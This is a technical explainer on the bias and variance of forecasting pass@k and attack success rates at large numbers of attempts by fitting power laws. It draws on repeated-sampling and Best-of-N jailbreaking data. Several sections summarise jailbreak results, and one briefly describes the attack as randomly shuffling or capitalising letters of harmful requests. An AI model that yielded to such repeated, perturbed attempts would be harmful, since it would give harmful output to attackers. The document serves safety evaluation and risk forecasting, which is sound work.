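# Bias and variance in extrapolating pass@k curves with fitted power laws

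## Success rates over many attempts and the curves they form

Language models sample their output at random, so a model that fails at a task on one attempt may succeed on the next. A programmer with an automatic test suite can run a weak model hundreds of times and keep whatever passes. Someone who wants harmful instructions from a chatbot can likewise keep asking. Evaluators therefore measure pass@k, the probability that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark.

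Measuring pass@k directly is difficult when k is large because it takes so many attempts. Suppose an evaluator can run 100 attempts at each of 500 tasks, or 50,000 in all, but needs the success rate at 10,000 attempts per task. That would take five million attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) poses the problem as predicting pass@k for a much larger k from roughly 1 to 100 attempts per task. Such predictions matter because model providers serve hundreds of millions of people a day, so a harmful response too rare to appear in an ordinary test can still appear in use. Many evaluations are smaller than this example. *Guided-RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, used 128 attempts at each problem from the AIME mathematics competition but only 16 at each problem from MATH, a larger and easier set.

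Evaluators usually estimate the success rate at large k by plotting it against k for the values they can measure, fitting a power law, and extending the line. Whether this extrapolation can be trusted depends on what produces the curve.

### What pass@k measures

A task is one benchmark problem or, in an attack test, one harmful request. An attempt is one independent sample from the model on one task, scored as a success or a failure. Each task has a success probability p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

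This p depends on the whole test set-up, not just the task. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) points out that changing the length limit, the code that extracts the answer or the scorer changes the quantity being measured. Another model may do better or worse on the same task, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that p measures difficulty only relative to one agent and one grader. Sampling temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are, also matters. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that, for one small model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. An evaluator who samples at 0.2 but wants to predict success rates at 0.8 is therefore forecasting the wrong curve.

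For one task the arithmetic is short. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01, a hundred attempts give at least one success about 63% of the time. With p = 0.0001, the same hundred attempts give about 1%, and it takes 10,000 to reach 63%. These figures assume that attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues note that this assumption excludes any method in which later attempts use information from earlier ones, such as repairing code from its error messages or adapting an attack to the last refusal.

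For a benchmark, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the tasks. When a success is a harmful response, the same quantity goes by the name attack success rate at k, or ASR@k. The failure rate is

R(k) = 1 − pass@k = the average of (1 − p)^k over tasks.

R(k) is often the easier one to think about, because at large k the interesting part is whatever remains unsolved.

Pass@k for a benchmark is calculated by applying the formula to each task and then averaging the results. Averaging p first can give a different answer. For example, if a benchmark has two tasks, one with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.001, then after ten attempts the model has almost certainly solved the first and almost certainly not the second, so pass@10 is about 50%. Putting the average p of 0.2505 into the formula gives 94%. Averaging p first never understates pass@k, and it overstates it whenever tasks differ in difficulty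 and k is above 1.

### Estimating pass@k from n attempts

Nobody knows p, only that a task had c successes in n attempts. The standard estimator comes from Chen and colleagues, who introduced it for programming problems with n = 200 and k up to 100. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the estimate for one task is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and the estimate of pass@k is the average of this over tasks.

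Suppose n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3. Three of the ten attempts can be chosen in C(10, 3) = 120 ways. Eight attempts failed, so C(8, 3) = 56 of those groups contain only failures. The estimated chance that three attempts all fail is 56/120, or 0.467, and the estimated chance of at least one success is 0.533. Any three of the ten attempts, picked without looking at the results, are three independent attempts at the task, so each group gives an unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one success. The estimator averages all 120 groups, so its expected value is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k for any p.

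There are two more obvious approaches, and both are worse. An evaluator could make exactly k attempts and record whether any succeeded. That is unbiased but noisy. Or the evaluator could put the observed rate, 2/10, into the formula, which gives 1 − 0.8^3 = 0.488. This estimate comes out too low on average, since (1 − p)^k curves in such a way that underestimating p raises the apparent failure rate by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. (So the two shortcuts err in opposite directions: pooling tasks overstates pass@k, while plugging in each task's observed rate understates it.)

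When k = n, the only possible group of k attempts is the full set, so the estimate for a task is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, and pass@n is the share of tasks with at least one success. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work with 25 tasks and eight attempts at each, a Gemini model never fully passed 6 of the tasks in one setting, so its pass@8 is 76%. An Opus model never fully passed 8, so its pass@8 is 68%. *Bank-World* instead reports the similarly named pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Opus does better than Gemini on pass^8, with 24% to Gemini's 0%.

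The estimator cannot be computed for k > n, because ten attempts, for example, contain no group of eleven. No other estimator built from n attempts is unbiased for k > n, because the expected value of any statistic computed from c is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, whereas (1 − p)^k has degree k. Singh and Singh draw much stronger conclusions from the same fact, which a later section discusses. For the evaluator with 100 attempts per task, the measured range ends at k = 100, and any estimate between there and the target k of 10,000 depends on an assumption about the shape of the curve.

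### Two data sets with 10,000 attempts

Most of the work on such forecasts draws on two collections of attempts from 2024. Both contain enough attempts per task to check a forecast. A researcher can extrapolate from only a few of each task's attempts and compare the result with the model's actual success rate at k = 10,000.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) collected repeated attempts at mathematics and programming tasks. They ran two Llama 3 models 10,000 times on each task in four sets: 128 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, 128 harder problems from MATH, 130 problems in the proof-checking language Lean, and the competitive programming problems of CodeContests. They also ran smaller models from the Gemma and Pythia families on MATH and CodeContests. A fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, asks for repairs to real software and costs much more per attempt, so they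 stopped at 250 attempts per task.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from completing 15.9% of the software repairs with one attempt to 56% with 250. Pythia-160M, a tiny model even then, went from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 82.9% on MATH at k = 100 to 98.44% at k = 10,000, which left only 2 of the 128 tasks unsolved, so the far end of a curve can depend on very few tasks. Brown and colleagues found that a power law for the logarithm of the success rate described most of their curves. They also said that the fit was less exact than that of the known scaling laws for training, and that the Lean problems were the most obvious exception.

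"Large Language Monkeys" also reports scoring errors. The one GSM8K problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never "solved" in 10,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer. Of 122 CodeContests problems with known Python solutions, 35 had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same code. An occasional mis-scored task has little effect at k = 1, but at k = 10,000, when only a handful of tasks remain unsolved, such tasks may account for a good part of the failure rate.

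The attack data come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024). With up to 10,000 attempts per harmful request, the attack reached success rates of 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ASR@k roughly followed a power law over many orders of magnitude. An appendix to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes one difference from the sampling of Brown and colleagues. Attempts at a request ran in batches of 60 and stopped once one had succeeded or the total reached 10,000. So n is not fixed, and dividing successes by attempts overstates p on average, because a lucky early success ends the count. Schaeffer and colleagues regard this as a second-order correction to their results.

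All of these models are long out of date, and their success rates are only of historical interest. The attempts are still useful as data, and Singh and Singh were still working from Brown and colleagues' public release in 2026.

### How exponential tasks add up to a power law

On any single task, failure falls exponentially, because each further attempt multiplies the chance of having failed so far by the same factor, 1 − p. Yet when both groups averaged over tasks, they saw failure fall much more slowly, roughly as a power law. If R(k) is proportional to k^(−b), each doubling of k multiplies failure by 2^(−b), so with b = 0.3 it takes ten times as many attempts to cut failure in half. Schaeffer and colleagues list fitted exponents from 0.19 to 0.37 for Pythia models on MATH and from 0.26 to 0.49 for text attacks on the commercial models.

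This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. Two imaginary benchmarks could both have a pass@1 of 50%, one because every task has p = 0.5 and the other because p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the second benchmark, R(k) is exactly 1/(k + 1).

| k | R(k) if every p = 0.5 | R(k) if p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^(−31) | 0.0099 |

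The failure rate on each task in the second benchmark still falls exponentially with k. But as k grows, the model solves the easy tasks, so the average failure rate increasingly depends on harder tasks, whose failure rates fall more slowly.

After k attempts, the model has solved nearly all tasks whose per-attempt success probability p is well above 1/k, and hardly any with p well below it. The failure rate R(k) is therefore, to within a constant factor, the share of tasks with p below about 1/k. If the share of tasks with p below x shrinks in proportion to x^b as x goes to zero, then R(k) shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) as k grows.

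Schaeffer and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let the density of p over tasks behave like C·p^(b−1) near zero, for some positive constants C and b. Then for large k

R(k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function and Γ(b) is just a number once b is fixed. (They state the result for −log(pass@k), which is nearly equal to R(k) once failures are rare.) With b = 1 the density is flat near zero, as in the evenly spread benchmark. With b below 1, as in all the fits above, the density climbs without limit towards zero, meaning that tasks pile up at the nearly impossible end. This end of the distribution is the left tail.

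They also proved the converse. If failure falls as k^(−b) for large k, then under mild regularity conditions the density must behave like p^(b−1) near zero. The exponent therefore depends only on the hardest tasks in the benchmark, and whether an easy task has p = 0.25 or 0.75 does not affect it.

More than one derivation gives this result. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already obtained a power law by assuming that failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to 1. This power law matched Brown and colleagues' curves with an exponent of around 0.35. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the general formula in two lines by a change of variable.

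Levi also showed, however, that a different assumption fits the same curves about as well: successive attempts are correlated, so each adds less than the one before. A good fit to the aggregate curve is therefore not enough to determine which explanation is correct. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the tasks one by one and found exponential decline on each, but this is weaker support than it looks because they used the estimator of Chen and colleagues, which produces a nearly exponential curve from almost any count of successes. The better reason to prefer their account is that Brown and colleagues drew every attempt separately from the same model with the same prompt, so there was nothing to correlate the attempts.

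The power law requires the density of p to have a particular shape near zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes a case where the density vanishes extremely fast near zero and failure falls faster than any power of k. Something similar happened with Llama 3 8B in the attack data. Every request succeeded within the permitted attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests, and the curve dropped away from the straight line that the other models followed. The converse theorem also assumes that no appreciable share of tasks has p exactly equal to zero, but a task with a wrong reference answer may well have p = 0. One such task in 128 would keep R(k) from ever falling below about 0.8%, so a power law, which goes to zero, would eventually be too optimistic.

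Both theorems apply only to large k. In the evenly spread benchmark, the power law is 1/k and the true value is 1/(k + 1), so the law is wrong by a factor of two at k = 1 and by 1% at k = 100. For other distributions, the power law may become accurate only at much larger k. It also fails when k is too large, because a real benchmark has finitely many tasks. Once k is well beyond 1/p for the hardest solvable task, only that task is left and the decline becomes exponential again. The straight part of the curve lies between these extremes, and an evaluator with 100 attempts per task may not have reached it.

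## How the line is fitted and extended

Once the attempts are in, fitting the line is quick. The evaluator works through these steps:

1. Make n attempts at each of the m tasks and count the successes on each task.
2. Choose a grid of values of k between 1 and n. For each task and each k on the grid, estimate pass@k from the count, using the estimator of Chen and colleagues.
3. At each k, average the estimates over tasks. This gives the aggregate curve.
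4. Transform the averages so that a power law would look like a straight line when plotted against log k.
5. Fit a straight line through the transformed points by least squares.
6. Extend the line to the target k and read off its height there.
7. Undo the transformation, which turns that height into a forecast of pass@k.

Pass@k has to be averaged over tasks before the logarithm is taken. A task with no successes has an estimated pass@k of zero at every k, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so an evaluator who took logs task by task would have to drop the hardest tasks. Brown and colleagues adapted their formula from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which related training compute to the mean of the log pass rate over coding problems. They replaced training compute with k and took the log of the mean instead.

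Step 4 leaves the most room for confusion, because at least three different transformations go by the name of a power-law fit.

### Three regressions with one name

All three have log k on the horizontal axis. They differ in what goes on the vertical axis:

- **Form (a)** uses log(−log pass@k). A straight line then means −log pass@k = a·k^(−b), so pass@k = exp(−a·k^(−b)).
- **Form (b)** uses log R(k), the log of the failure rate. A straight line means R(k) = a·k^(−b), so pass@k = 1 − a·k^(−b).
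- **Form (c)** uses log pass@k. A straight line means pass@k = C·k^s, where the slope s is positive because success rises with k.

The logs here are natural logs. Another base would change a in form (a) but leave b alone.

Brown et al. and Hughes et al. both fitted form (a). Form (b) is the closest to the theory, in which R(k) itself eventually falls as k^(−b). Kazdan et al. attribute the standard regression to the same two groups but give its equation as form (c), so later tests of "the" regression method may not be testing form (a).

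The forms differ in whether they keep pass@k between 0 and 1. In form (a), a·k^(−b) is always positive, so the forecast stays between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as k grows. Form (b) cannot exceed 1 either, but it can give a negative pass@k at small k if a is above 1. Form (c) has no upper limit, so any rising line on that plot eventually gives a pass@k above 1. Kazdan and colleagues often got such forecasts and capped them at 1 before computing errors.

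Form (c) is less unrealistic when success is very rare. Brown and colleagues report that Gemma-2B's pass@k on CodeContests rose from 0.02% at k = 1 to 7.1% at k = 10,000. A form (c) line through those two points has a slope of about 0.64 and does not reach 100% until k is around 600,000. For a model that already solves a third of the tasks, the line reaches 100% at a much smaller k.

### A worked example

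Suppose the success probabilities p follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 3. Its density behaves like p^(−0.7) near zero, so the exponent for large k is 0.3. Schaeffer and colleagues derive pass@k for any beta distribution, and for whole numbers of attempts their formula reduces to a product that anyone can check on a calculator:

R(k) = (3/3.3) × (4/4.3) × … × ((k + 2)/(k + 2.3)).

This gives a pass@k of 0.091 at k = 1, 0.373 at 10, 0.666 at 100, 0.831 at 1,000 and 0.915 at 10,000.

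Suppose an evaluator knows only the exact values at k = 1 and k = 10 and wants a forecast for k = 1,000. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in k multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. The evaluator can calculate that factor from the two known values, then apply it twice to the value at k = 10, since 1,000 is two tenfold increases from 10.

Form (a) uses −log pass@k, which is 2.398 at k = 1 and 0.985 at k = 10. Under the power law, each tenfold increase in k multiplies this quantity by 0.985/2.398 = 0.411. Two more tenfold increases give 0.985 × 0.411² = 0.166 at k = 1000, so the forecast for pass@1000 is exp(−0.166) = 0.847.

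Form (b) uses R(k), which falls from 0.909 to 0.627, a factor of 0.689. Two more steps at that factor give 0.627 × 0.689² = 0.298, so the forecast is 1 − 0.298 = 0.702.

Form (c) extrapolates pass@k itself, which rises from 0.091 to 0.373, a factor of 4.11. Two more steps at the same factor give 0.373 × 4.11² = 6.3, or 630% of the tasks.

| k | True pass@k | Form (a) | Form (b) | Form (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
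| 100 | 0.666 | 0.667 | 0.568 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.831 | 0.847 | 0.702 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.915 | 0.934 | 0.795 | 25.9 |

All three lines pass through the same two points, which have no sampling error, so the lines differ only because of the choice of vertical axis.

Form (a) does well here, but less well than it appears in the table when judged by failure rate. At k = 10,000 it forecasts a failure rate of 0.066, more than a fifth below the true rate of 0.085. Neither form recovers the exponent of 0.3. The fitted value of b is 0.386 for form (a) and 0.162 for form (b). The next section explains why lines fitted at small k produce these errors.

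Forms (a) and (b) do converge once failures are rare. Since pass@k = 1 − R,

−log pass@k = R + R²/2 + R³/3 + …,

and when R is small everything after the first term is negligible. At R = 0.01 the left side is 0.01005, so the two forms are plotting practically the same number. At R = 0.9 it is 2.3, and they are not. If the evaluator in the example had drawn lines through k = 1,000 and k = 10,000 instead, form (a) would forecast 0.980 at k = 1,000,000 and form (b) 0.979. The true value is 0.979. (Form (c) would forecast 1.11, which is still impossible.)

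The slopes differ for the same reason. At any k, the local exponent of −log pass@k is larger than that of R(k). It is about 5% larger when R is 0.1, 44% larger when R is 0.5, and nearly four times as large when R is 0.9. So an exponent fitted with form (a) on a hard benchmark cannot be used unchanged in form (b), even though both exponents are written as b.

### Where to put the points

With more than two points on the curve, the evaluator has to decide which values of k to include. If every whole number from 1 to n is used, the fit depends mostly on the right-hand end of the curve, because large values of k are crowded together on a log scale. With n = 100, ninety of the points lie above k = 10, the midpoint of the log axis, and half lie above k = 50, in the last 15% of the axis. Spacing the values evenly in log k gives equal weight to equal lengths of the axis.

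Kazdan and colleagues define the standard regression as a sum over every k up to the number of attempts. Brown and colleagues used 40 log-spaced values of k up to 10,000 and removed duplicates, which arise at small k because the points are close together and k must be a whole number. Hughes and colleagues also used log spacing, and say they did so to avoid giving too much weight to the many points at large k.

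Fitting the line to log-spaced values of k may not be the best choice for a forecast. In theory, a power law is guaranteed only at large k, so the crowded right-hand end of the fitted range most resembles the curve beyond it. In the beta example, a form (b) line fitted at k = 1, 10 and 100 forecasts 0.79 at k = 1,000, while one fitted at every k from 1 to 100 forecasts 0.81, which is closer to the true 0.83. In real data, however, the points at the right-hand end are heavily correlated, so adding more of them provides little new information.

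Dropping the first few points is a more direct way to get the same benefit. Hughes and colleagues ignored the first five points on their grid. In the beta example, a form (b) line through k = 10 and k = 100 gives a forecast of 0.822 at k = 1,000, against 0.702 for the line through k = 1 and k = 10. The choice hardly matters for form (a) here, where the forecast moves from 0.847 to 0.845. Dropping points also shortens the measured range, which is already very short for an evaluator with only 16 attempts per task. The first five points cover different values of k on different grids, so a published fit should include the smallest k used.

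### On which scale to measure the error

Least squares minimises the sum of squared gaps between the points and the fitted curve, so the result depends on the scale used to measure those gaps. Three groups fitted form (a), each on a different scale. Brown and colleagues minimised the error in pass@k itself, using a general curve-fitting routine. Schaeffer and colleagues minimised the error in −log pass@k to get their published parameters. Hughes and colleagues ran a linear regression on log(−log ASR@k), the only one of the three methods that fits a straight line.

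If the points lay exactly on a power law, fits on all three scales would find the same one. Real points never do, so the fit depends on how much weight each scale gives to errors at different values of pass@k. An error of 0.001 in pass@k counts as 0.001 everywhere on the raw scale. On the −log scale, it counts as about 0.05 where pass@k is 0.02 and about 0.001 where pass@k is 0.98, so the fit gives the most weight to the left end of the curve, where success is rare. On the log(−log) scale, it counts as about 0.013 at 0.02 and 0.05 at 0.98, with a minimum of about 0.003 where pass@k is 37%. This fit therefore gives extra weight to both ends, and the most to points where pass@k is close to 1.

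Giving weight to the near-1 end of the curve seems right in principle for forecasting how much will remain unsolved, but that end depends on very few tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, leaves only 2 of the 128 MATH problems unsolved at k = 10,000, so scoring one problem differently would halve the failure rate or raise it by half, and move the point a long way on the log scale. The point would move much less on the raw scale, which is also the only one of the three that can represent every possible estimate. An estimate of 0 has no logarithm and an estimate of exactly 1 has no log(−log), so an evaluator using the log(−log) scale must discard both.

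### Adding a ceiling

Every version of forms (a) and (b) with a positive exponent assumes that the model eventually solves every task. If some tasks have p = 0, the natural fix is to add a third parameter L, the level at which the curve flattens out. Form (a) then becomes pass@k = L·exp(−a·k^(−b)).

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a paper on repeated attacks with 100 attempts per request, based its forecast on a beta distribution. Because a large share of the requests never succeeded, the fit allowed some fraction of them to have a per-attempt success probability of exactly zero, which caps the attack success rate at 1 minus that fraction. The fit was still poor because the model could not represent both the requests that succeeded on nearly every attempt and the long tail that succeeded only rarely.

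A ceiling is also hard to estimate from a curve that is still rising. In the beta example, the true ceiling is 1. Fitting form (a) with a ceiling exactly through the true values at k = 1, 10 and 100 gives L slightly above 0.99. But if the evaluator had measured pass@100 as 0.65 instead of 0.666, L would be 0.93, and if they had measured 0.68, L would be 1.06. An error of about 1.5 percentage points can therefore falsely imply that 7% of the benchmark's tasks are impossible, or give a ceiling above 100%.

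Apparent plateaus can also come from grading. Hughes and colleagues saw their curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten at large k. For some requests, the attack stopped because an automatic classifier marked a response as harmful, but human graders later judged that response harmless. Those requests then permanently counted as failures, even though the attack never resumed.

The curve can also bend the other way. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which models the same attack with tools from physics, finds that the attack success rate does not follow a clean power law. Others had reported a switch from a power law to faster, exponential improvement at large k, and the paper finds this switch consistent with the limited number of requests in the data sets. An extended line includes neither a plateau nor such a switch unless the evaluator adds it.

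### What the published parameters mean

Schaeffer and colleagues published values of a and b for form (a), using the attempts that Brown and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues had collected. On its own, a is hard to interpret. It helps to rewrite the formula as

pass@k = exp(−(k/k₀)^(−b)), where k₀ = a^(1/b).

The fitted law reaches exp(−1), or 37%, at k₀ attempts, and b determines how quickly the curve rises around that point. The first two columns below come from Schaeffer and colleagues, and the rest follow from the formula.

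| Model and tasks | a | b | Law at k = 1 | k₀ | Law at k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, MATH | 8.026 | 0.194 | 0.03% | 46,000 | 26% |
| Pythia 160M, MATH | 6.591 | 0.280 | 0.14% | 840 | 61% |
| Pythia 12B, MATH | 4.113 | 0.370 | 1.6% | 46 | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, text attacks | 6.296 | 0.256 | 0.18% | 1,300 | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text attacks | 3.436 | 0.312 | 3.2% | 52 | 82% |
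| GPT-4o, text attacks | 3.639 | 0.395 | 2.6% | 26 | 91% |

By this measure the largest Pythia model needs about a thousandth as many attempts as the smallest to reach the same 37%.

Some of these figures can be checked against measurements. Brown and colleagues measured Pythia-160M at 0.27% with one attempt and 57% with 10,000, where the law gives 0.14% and 61%. Hughes and colleagues measured 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 10,000 attempts, where the law gives 91% and 82%. Even within the range of the data, before any extrapolation, the law is off by two to four percentage points at 10,000 attempts and by a factor of two at one attempt.

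Brown and colleagues noticed that the curves of different models in one family, plotted against log k, look like the same S-shaped curve shifted left or right. If the curves were exact shifted copies and each followed form (a) exactly, all models in a family would have the same b and differ only in k₀. But across the seven Pythia models that Schaeffer and colleagues list, b increases steadily with model size. Either the curves are not quite copies of each other, or they are not quite power laws and the fitted b depends on which stretch of the curve falls within 10,000 attempts. The second possibility is worse for forecasting, because b would then change as k grows.

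The exponent depends on the form of attack as well as the model. Hughes and colleagues used an attack that alters the request at random on each attempt, for example by shuffling or capitalising letters. When they repeated the unaltered request instead, the attack success rate rose with a shallower slope on every model.

### A forecast from 1,000 attempts to 10,000

Hughes and colleagues also tested how well such a line predicts. They fitted form (a) to only the first 1,000 attempts per request and extended it to 10,000 attempts for text attacks and 7,200 for image and audio attacks. They did this for 100 bootstrapped curves (curves recomputed from resampled data) and took the mean and standard deviation of the predictions.

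The average error in the forecast attack success rate was 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio, or 4.6 overall. The paper describes the forecasts as accurate, which seems fair for a rough estimate of risk. The forecasts were best where the final success rate was low, as with image attacks on Gemini Pro (25%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (33%).

The forecasts were consistently too low where the final rate was high. This is the more important result for safety, because the method understated the danger for the most vulnerable models. Part of the cause is that −log ASR@k bends slightly downwards on the log-log plot for GPT-4o and some others, so the attack improves faster than a straight line predicts. In the beta example, however, form (a) forecast too much success, so a forecaster cannot correct for the bias by always adjusting in the same direction.

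An average error of 4 or 5 percentage points is relatively large when the model resists only a small share of requests. GPT-4o resisted 11% of the text requests after 10,000 attempts. If a forecast of the attack success rate had been 4.4 points too low, it would have put the resisted share at about 15%, overstating it by 40%.

The test was also fairly easy. Hughes and colleagues started from 1,000 attempts per request and extrapolated by at most a factor of ten. An evaluator with 100 attempts per task and a target of 10,000 has a tenth of the data and has to extrapolate by a factor of 100.

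## Why a fit to small k gives the wrong exponent

A straight line has one slope, while a curve has a different slope at every point. The local exponent is the slope at one value of k on logarithmic axes, with its sign reversed. For form (b), it measures how fast R(k) is falling at that k. An evaluator can approximate it by comparing failure at k and at 2k. If doubling the attempts takes failure from 50% to 40%, the local exponent around there is log(50/40)/log 2, or 0.32. Form (a) uses −log pass@k in place of R(k), and the two local exponents are related by

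exponent in form (a) = exponent in form (b) × R / ((1 − R) × (−log(1 − R))).

If the curve is an exact power law, the local exponent is the same everywhere, so the fitted exponent doesn't depend on the range of k used. Otherwise, the fitted exponent is an average of the local exponents in the fitted range. A line through two points gives the unweighted average over log k between them, while a least-squares line through points evenly spaced in log k gives the most weight to the middle of the range.

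An accurate forecast, however, requires the average local exponent between n and the target k. If a form (b) line passes through the curve at n but its exponent is smaller than that average by δ, the forecast failure rate is too high by a factor of (target k / n)^δ. In the earlier beta example, the line through k = 1 and k = 10 has an exponent of 0.162, while the average local exponent between k = 10 and k = 1,000 is 0.285. The difference is 0.123, so the forecast failure rate at k = 1,000 is too high by a factor of 100^0.123 = 1.76 (0.298 instead of 0.169).

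The curve's average slope can differ between small and large k because it depends on different tasks in each range. Failures at k attempts come mainly from tasks whose per-attempt success probability p is below about 1/k. The slope from k = 1 to k = 100 therefore reflects how tasks are distributed between p = 1 and p = 0.01, while the slope from k = 100 to k = 10,000 reflects how they are distributed between p = 0.01 and p = 0.0001. The distribution may have a different shape in these two ranges of p.

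### More attempts help, but more tasks do not

A bigger benchmark would not fix this error, because the forecast of 0.298 already came from exact values of the curve, as if the evaluator had tested infinitely many tasks. Testing more tasks at the same n brings the measured points closer to the true curve, which is still bent.

With more attempts per task, the evaluator can fit the line at larger k. In the beta example, a form (b) line through k = 1 and k = 10 has an exponent of 0.16. The exponent is 0.27 through 10 and 100, and 0.30 through 100 and 1,000, which is the true value for large k. Singh and Singh make the general point that tasks and attempts per task are not substitutes. A fixed budget of 50,000 attempts could be split into 5,000 tasks with ten attempts each or 50 tasks with a thousand each. The second design has much less of this bias but much more sampling noise.

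*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) gives an example of a difference that is hard to see at small k. Suppose one task has p = 0.001 and another has p = 0.00001. With 4,096 attempts, the model solves the first with probability 0.98 and the second with probability 0.04. With 256 attempts, the model has at least a 77% chance of failing every attempt on each task, so the two will usually look identical.

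Kazdan and colleagues criticize curve fitting but allow that it might work better for frontier labs, which can run many more attempts than their own tests used. That seems right for this bias, as long as the target k does not grow with the budget. A lab that uses 10,000 attempts per task to forecast pass@k at a hundred million is still fitting a line to one part of the distribution and using it to forecast another.

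### Why the curve bends at small k

For a beta distribution, the bending can be worked out exactly. Let p have parameters α and β, so that the exponent for large k is α. Schaeffer and colleagues give the exact failure rate, which in terms of the beta function B is

R(k) = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

It follows that R(k + 1) is R(k) multiplied by (k + β)/(k + α + β). One more attempt therefore removes a fraction α/(k + α + β) of the remaining failure. On a pure power law with exponent α, one more attempt would remove a fraction of about α/k. The beta curve behaves roughly like a power law that has a head start of about β attempts, and its local exponent in form (b) is approximately

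αk / (k + β + (α − 1)/2).

With α = 0.3 and β = 3, this is 0.3k/(k + 2.65). It starts at 0.08 when k = 1, reaches half its final value of 0.3 when k is between 2 and 3, and comes within 10% of that value at about k = 24 and within 1% at about k = 260. So in form (b) the fitted exponent is too low, and the forecast failure rate is too high.

The number of attempts this takes on another benchmark depends on β, which depends on how hard the benchmark is. The mean of p under a beta distribution is α/(α + β), which equals pass@1. For a given α, a benchmark with a tenth of the pass@1 has about ten times the β, and its local exponent takes about ten times as many attempts to settle. When success is rare, the local exponent comes within 10% of its final value after roughly 9α/pass@1 attempts. In the beta distributions that Levi fitted, α was around 0.35 and β was between 2 and 20. This puts the number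 of attempts needed somewhere between 15 and 180, so 100 attempts per task may or may not be enough.

When pass@1 is small, R(k) falls slowly at first for any distribution of p, not just the beta, because its local exponent at k = 1 is at most pass@1/(1 − pass@1). Pythia-160M had a pass@1 of 0.27% on MATH, so its local exponent in form (b) began at 0.003 or less. Some bend is also unavoidable because a power law extrapolated to k = 0 gives an infinite failure rate, while the actual failure rate with no attempts is exactly 1.

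In form (a) the logarithm adds a second bend, in the opposite direction. The expansion from the previous section was

−log pass@k = R + R²/2 + R³/3 + …

If R falls as k^(−0.3), then R² falls as k^(−0.6) and R³ as k^(−0.9), so the sum of R and the extra terms falls more steeply than R alone. When R is small, the local exponent in form (a) is too high by a fraction of about R/2.

This error takes far longer to disappear than the head start does. In the beta example, R/2 drops to 1% only when k reaches about 1.2 million, whereas form (b) was within 1% after 260 attempts. The difference is consistent with the orders of magnitude that Schaeffer and colleagues derive. For a beta distribution, the leading correction is smaller than the main term by a factor of k in form (b), but only by a factor of k^α in form (a) when α is below 1.

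The table shows local exponents for two benchmarks. One is the Beta(0.3, 3) example, with a pass@1 of 9%. The other has the same α but a β of about 111, which lowers pass@1 to 0.27%, as low as Pythia-160M's.

| k | Form (a), pass@1 = 9% | Form (b), pass@1 = 9% | Form (a), pass@1 = 0.27% | Form (b), pass@1 = 0.27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.025 |
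| 100 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The values in all four columns approach 0.3. With form (b), they approach it from below on both benchmarks. With form (a), they start above 0.3 on the easier benchmark. On the harder one, they start below 0.3, rise above it and then fall back toward it.

The direction of the forecast error therefore depends on both the transformation and how far along its curve the model is. If an evaluator draws a line through the exact values at k = 10 and k = 100 and extends it to k = 10,000, form (a) forecasts a pass@k of 93.3% on the easier benchmark and form (b) forecasts 90.5%, while the true value is 91.5%. On the harder benchmark, form (a) forecasts 68% and form (b) only 41%, while the true value is 74%. Form (b) is slightly closer on the easier benchmark, but form (a) is much closer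 on the harder one, where its two errors partly cancel, though nothing in the theory requires them to.

Checking whether the local exponent has stopped changing catches the worst cases, such as form (b) on the harder benchmark, but it can mislead. In form (a) on that benchmark, the local exponent is 0.38 at k = 100 and 0.39 at k = 1,000. An evaluator who saw so little change over a tenfold range of k would probably conclude that the curve had settled, but the exponent is still almost a third too high.

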